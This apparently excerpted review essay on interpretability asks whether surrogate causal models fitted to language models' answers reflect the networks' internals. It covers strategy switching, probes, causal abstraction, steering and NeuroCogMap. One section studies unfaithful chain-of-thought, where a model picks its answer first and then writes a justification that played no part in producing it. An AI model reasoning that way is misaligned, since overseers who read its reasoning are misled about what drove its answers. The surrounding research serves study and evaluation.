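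Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave language models 3,000 puzzles of this kind, with 3 to 16 variables and ten different rules. They tested a reasoning model and an ordinary instruction-following model from each of the DeepSeek and Qwen families. Another language model, Kimi K2, then labelled each solution as pair-by-pair checking (which Hu and colleagues call permutation), elimination or invalid.

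With three variables, the models mostly checked pair by pair, but they switched to elimination as the number of variables grew. DeepSeek's reasoning model stayed almost perfectly accurate throughout, so a surrogate fitted to its answers would not have shown the switch.

Kimi K2's labels matched the researchers' hand labels on 86 of 100 solutions. That is accurate enough to detect a large switch between methods, provided that mistakes don't become more common as the puzzles grow. They might, because a long solution can mix the two methods and Kimi K2 had to choose one label. Puzzle size also leaves much of the choice of method unexplained. The best regression on the number of possible pairs and the number of trials had a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 0 would mean that these two numbers didn't improve the prediction at all.

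Hu and colleagues think the models weigh the benefits of each method against its costs. Their main evidence is that the switch was weaker, or absent in the Qwen models, when the lamp lights if exactly one of the two switches is on. They say that single trials rule out few pairs under this rule, so elimination isn't worth the effort. But a count of the pairs suggests otherwise. Suppose 8 of the 16 switches are on in the first trial:

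| The lamp lights when | Pairs left if it lights | Pairs left if it stays dark |
|---|---|---|
| Both switches are on | 28 | 92 |
| Exactly one switch is on | 64 | 56 |

If all 120 pairs are equally likely beforehand, an average of 77 pairs remain under the first rule and 60 under the second. Elimination therefore removes more pairs under the second rule, where the models avoided it, so they didn't avoid it because it was uninformative. But the remaining pairs are harder to write down under that rule. When the lamp lights under the first rule, both switches must be among the eight that are on, so a list of those eight is enough. Under the second rule, the solver has to remember that one switch comes from each group, which gets more complicated with every trial. The models may well have avoided elimination because it was laborious.

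The study also found some evidence that writing out the steps affects the answers. When DeepSeek's ordinary model had to give only the answer, its accuracy fell rapidly as the puzzles grew. With written steps, it lost accuracy only under the "exactly one" rule and its mirror image. But many models answer the collider questions consistently without writing anything, so a model could give its usual number and add an explanation that had no part in producing it.

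### Does the text show what drove the answer?

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 still chose the right option for 56% of a set of school science questions. The models' written reasoning suggests that they often recalled facts about the options, or guessed the missing question and answered that. When they guessed the question, their guess matched the original 83% of the time if they chose the right option, but only 9% of the time if they chose a wrong one.

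Balepur and colleagues ran three checks on whether the models' written reasoning was faithful, meaning it reflected what produced the answer. The models tended to give the same answer with and without written reasoning. GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. When the researchers planted cues among the options, such as a duplicate, the reasoning mentioned them.

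A model that chose its answer first and then wrote a defence of it would easily pass the first two checks. The third is harder to pass because the researchers knew what they had planted, but a model can mention a cue without having used it. Balepur and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee that the reasoning is faithful and call it "soft evidence", which seems the right weight to give it. The text is a good source of hypotheses about strategy, and the link between correct guesses and correct answers makes one of them more credible.

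Changing the network while it writes gives more direct evidence. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) altered some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. In one example, the unaltered model started a new line of thought with the word "alternatively". With the heads altered, it continued without switching and still reached the correct answer. The switch was therefore unnecessary for that answer, though a reader of the original text might have taken it for the decisive step.

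Dettki suggests checking whether the models' explanations mention unstated causes. This would be more informative if researchers also edited the explanations. They could take an explanation that mentions no unstated causes of social mobility, insert a sentence about schools and taxes, and let the model finish. If the sentence has the same effect as a leak, the model should become less certain that urbanization caused high mobility when the other stated cause is absent. If the model's estimate stays the same, finding such sentences in other explanations would tell us little about the leak.

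### Changing a variable inside the network

Researchers often train a simple program, called a probe, to predict something from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may never use it, as *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out in a study of chess reasoning.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a probe that used activations near the end of an agent's reasoning to predict how settled the next action was, with a rank correlation of 0.77. A baseline that used only length reached 0.64, so much of what the probe picked up may have been simple. Skipping part of one layer changed the action in up to 29% of cases. The paper counts this as disruption rather than control because the change wasn't aimed at any particular new action.

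In 2021, Geiger and colleagues developed a stricter test called causal abstraction, which treats a small model as a claim about the network. Each variable in the small model should correspond to some part of the network, and changing that part should have the same effect on the output as changing the variable. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, gives a simple example. A model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". Researchers copy activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of" into the Paris run. If the output becomes "Italy", the copied activations carried information about which country the city is in.

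The same method could test whether an open model represents "C2 is present" when it answers the collider questions. Suppose the model's fitted values are those of the graded apple grower, with a prior of 0.5, strengths of 0.6 and a leak of 0.3. Researchers find activations that seem to record whether the autumn was warm, and copy them from a run without a warm autumn into a run with one. The copied activations might carry the fact about the autumn, or they might just carry the other run's finished answer. With well-chosen runs, the two possibilities give different results:

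| Run to be changed, with its usual answer | Run copied from, with its answer | Result if the copy carries the autumn | Result if it carries the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late pruning, given late growth and a warm autumn: 55 | Late pruning, given no late growth and no warm autumn: 29 | 71 | 29 |
| Late pruning, given no late growth and a warm autumn: 29 | Late pruning, given late growth and no warm autumn: 71 | 29 | 71 |
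| Late growth, given a warm autumn but no late pruning: 72 | Late pruning, given late growth and no warm autumn: 71 | 30 | 71 |

In the first row, the correct result, 71, doesn't answer either of the original questions, so a network could hardly produce it by copying an answer. In the second row, the surrogate predicts that a real change to the autumn will have no effect, because the causes don't compete when the effect is absent.

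The leak is harder to test because no part of the prompt states it. Researchers could compare activations on prompts that mention other causes with activations on prompts that rule them out. The average difference is a direction in the network's activations, and they could add it to an ordinary prompt, a technique called steering. Suppose the model starts with a leak of 0.02, strengths of 0.9 and a prior of 0.5, and steering raises its answer for the effect with neither cause present from 2 to 20. The new leak is then 0.20, and the rest follows without further fitting:

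| | Before | Leak raised to 0.20 | All answers drift towards 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect, given neither cause | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Cause, given the effect but not the other cause | 98 | 82 | 80 |
| Cause, given no effect | 9 | 9 | 24 |

As when the prompt itself mentions other causes, only the last answer distinguishes a higher leak from a general drift.

Steering can also mislead when a direction doesn't represent the concept it is supposed to. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, found that directions supposedly representing concepts such as correctness often track which answer the model already gives a higher probability. In one of their models, a direction meant to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer was already more probable, right or wrong. A supposed leak direction might likewise only strengthen the model's existing preference.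 The table offers some protection against this error, because a rise from 2 to 20 goes against that preference.

A collider experiment would also benefit from a placebo, such as the name of the town in the story. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, looked inside eight open models for two factors that psychologists think produce jealousy: another person's superiority, and how much the area of comparison matters to one's sense of self. Changing the direction for either factor changed the models' judgments of jealousy, whereas changing a placebo direction, for the day of the week, had little effect.

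Shou and Guan's conclusion about how the two factors combine is less secure. They describe superiority as the trigger and personal relevance as a multiplier, but they also describe jealousy in the models as a linear combination of the two. A multiplier would have no effect without the trigger, whereas in a linear combination relevance adds the same amount whether or not anyone is superior. Similarly, finding separate directions for the collider's two causes wouldn't show that the network combines them by a noisy-OR.

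Even a successful experiment that copies activations shows only that some activations contribute to an answer in a particular setup, and leaves much of how the model reaches that answer unexplained. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats earlier warnings that the results can depend on the choice of prompts and on how researchers measure the change.

### How close researchers have come

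No published study seems to have tested a fitted leak or causal strength in this way. The nearest work concerns other quantities.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, began with behaviour, as the collider studies do. They asked Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to choose between two gambles that could pay $0, $50 or $100. The chosen gamble stayed, a new random one replaced the other, and the model chose again, 3,000 times in all. They used the gambles that stayed most often to map the model's preferences. They then looked for a direction in the network's activations that predicted this map, and added it to the activations while the model made new choices, such as between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000.

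Adding the direction made the model take more risks, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. A direction based on words for risk and safety had little effect, so the preferences inferred from the model's choices were a better guide to what influences its decisions than those words were. Zhu and colleagues selected the most responsive layer using the same four gambles on which they report the effect, which probably makes the effect look somewhat larger than it is. They also tested whether the choices became riskier or more cautious as expected, but not whether they changed by an amount that a fitted formula had predicted.

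Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, did make numerical predictions. Their surrogate has four fitted numbers and describes how examples in the prompt and steering together change the probability of a certain kind of answer:

log odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and b is the starting preference. The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of that kind of answer to the probability of the alternative. In Bayesian terms, the examples are evidence and steering changes the prior.

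The formula implies that the same change inside the network can have very different effects on the answers. If the log odds start at −4, a probability of 2%, steering that adds 2 raises the probability to 12%. If examples have already raised the log odds to −1, a probability of 27%, the same steering raises it to 73%. Across five sets of yes-or-no questions put to Llama-3.1-8B, the surrogate's predictions for steering strengths not used in fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

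This is stronger evidence than a fit to answers alone, because the surrogate predicted the effect of changing the network. It still doesn't establish that the network stores a prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, because any mechanism that adds a fixed amount to the log odds would behave the same way. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, that very strong steering broke the pattern, and that steering had no clear effect in some other models. The surrogate also fitted average answers better than individual ones, as the noisy-OR does.

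Other work covers parts of the task. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes to read conditional probabilities from activations, partly because the probabilities models state can depend on the wording of the prompt. A similar probe could estimate the probability a model assigns to the effect when neither cause is present, without asking it for a number. If the estimate were well above the leak fitted to the model's stated answers, its extreme answers might come from how it reports probabilities rather than from the probabilities it represents internally. *For What Reason?* (2026) probes and changes how models represent causation between parts of a text, but not the probability they assign to the effect.

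*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's activations under direct prompting and chain-of-thought, and then changes the features that differ. Dettki's thesis proposes something similar as a next step. The method could be useful for studying the collider questions, where chain-of-thought raises the index of rule-likeness in some models and lowers it in others.

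### What NeuroCogMap tests

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to connect the inside of language models with psychological models. It groups internal features that respond to similar text into "parcels", by analogy with brain regions, and finds 270 of them in Gemma2-2B. Language models help to describe what each parcel does and link it to abilities such as verification or causal reasoning. Changing a parcel tended to alter the output in the way expected from its description, which is evidence that the descriptions capture what the parcels do.

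The part most relevant to surrogate models concerns a game in which a player's first choice leads, with some uncertainty, to a second choice that may pay a reward. Psychologists already had a small model of how people play it, which mixes planning ahead with repeating whatever paid off before. NeuroCogMap looked for parcels that were active when a language model predicted certain players better than the small model did. An AI agent used these parcels to suggest what the small model was missing, such as keeping track of uncertainty, and a second agent wrote the improved versions. For comparison, the same agents also worked from the players' choices alone. The table gives the AIC on new players, where lower is better:

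| | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| Original small model | 268.8 | 478.3 |
| Improved using choices only | 268.7 | 473.5 |
| Improved using choices and parcels | 262.5 | 466.0 |

The parcels clearly supplied useful ideas for the improved model, but that model describes how people choose, and it was tested on whether it fitted people's choices better. Nobody fitted a surrogate to the language model's own answers and then looked for the surrogate's parameters among the parcels. NeuroCogMap's causal-reasoning ability is also far broader than a leak or a causal strength. For example, it is reportedly more active when a model avoids common misconceptions on a quiz. The map could help researchers choose where to look for a leak, but they would still have to run the experiment.

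### Prediction without a mechanism

A defender of the collider studies could reply that none of this is necessary. Dettki and colleagues present their causal models as descriptions of what the language models compute, to help "interpret and diagnose" behaviour, and such a description can be useful whatever procedure the network uses. For example, a doctor can tell from a leak near 0 that a language model may be too sure of the one listed illness that tests haven't ruled out. This is true whether the network applies Bayes' rule, follows four simple rules or adds up hundreds of rules of thumb.

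This is a good reply, but it means the summary must be judged by how well it forecasts on the prompts people will actually use. Even a little irrelevant text can change the fitted numbers, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4. The remedy is to fit the surrogate to medical cases with realistic notes, which is much easier than examining the inside of the network and also works for closed models.

An account of the network's internals is more useful when nobody can collect the model's answers in advance. If researchers knew which activations carry the allowance for unstated causes (the leak), they could check, before the model answered, whether a long and unfamiliar case had changed those activations. For now, anyone forecasting the model's answer to such a case has to assume that the case resembles the short stories used to estimate the leak.
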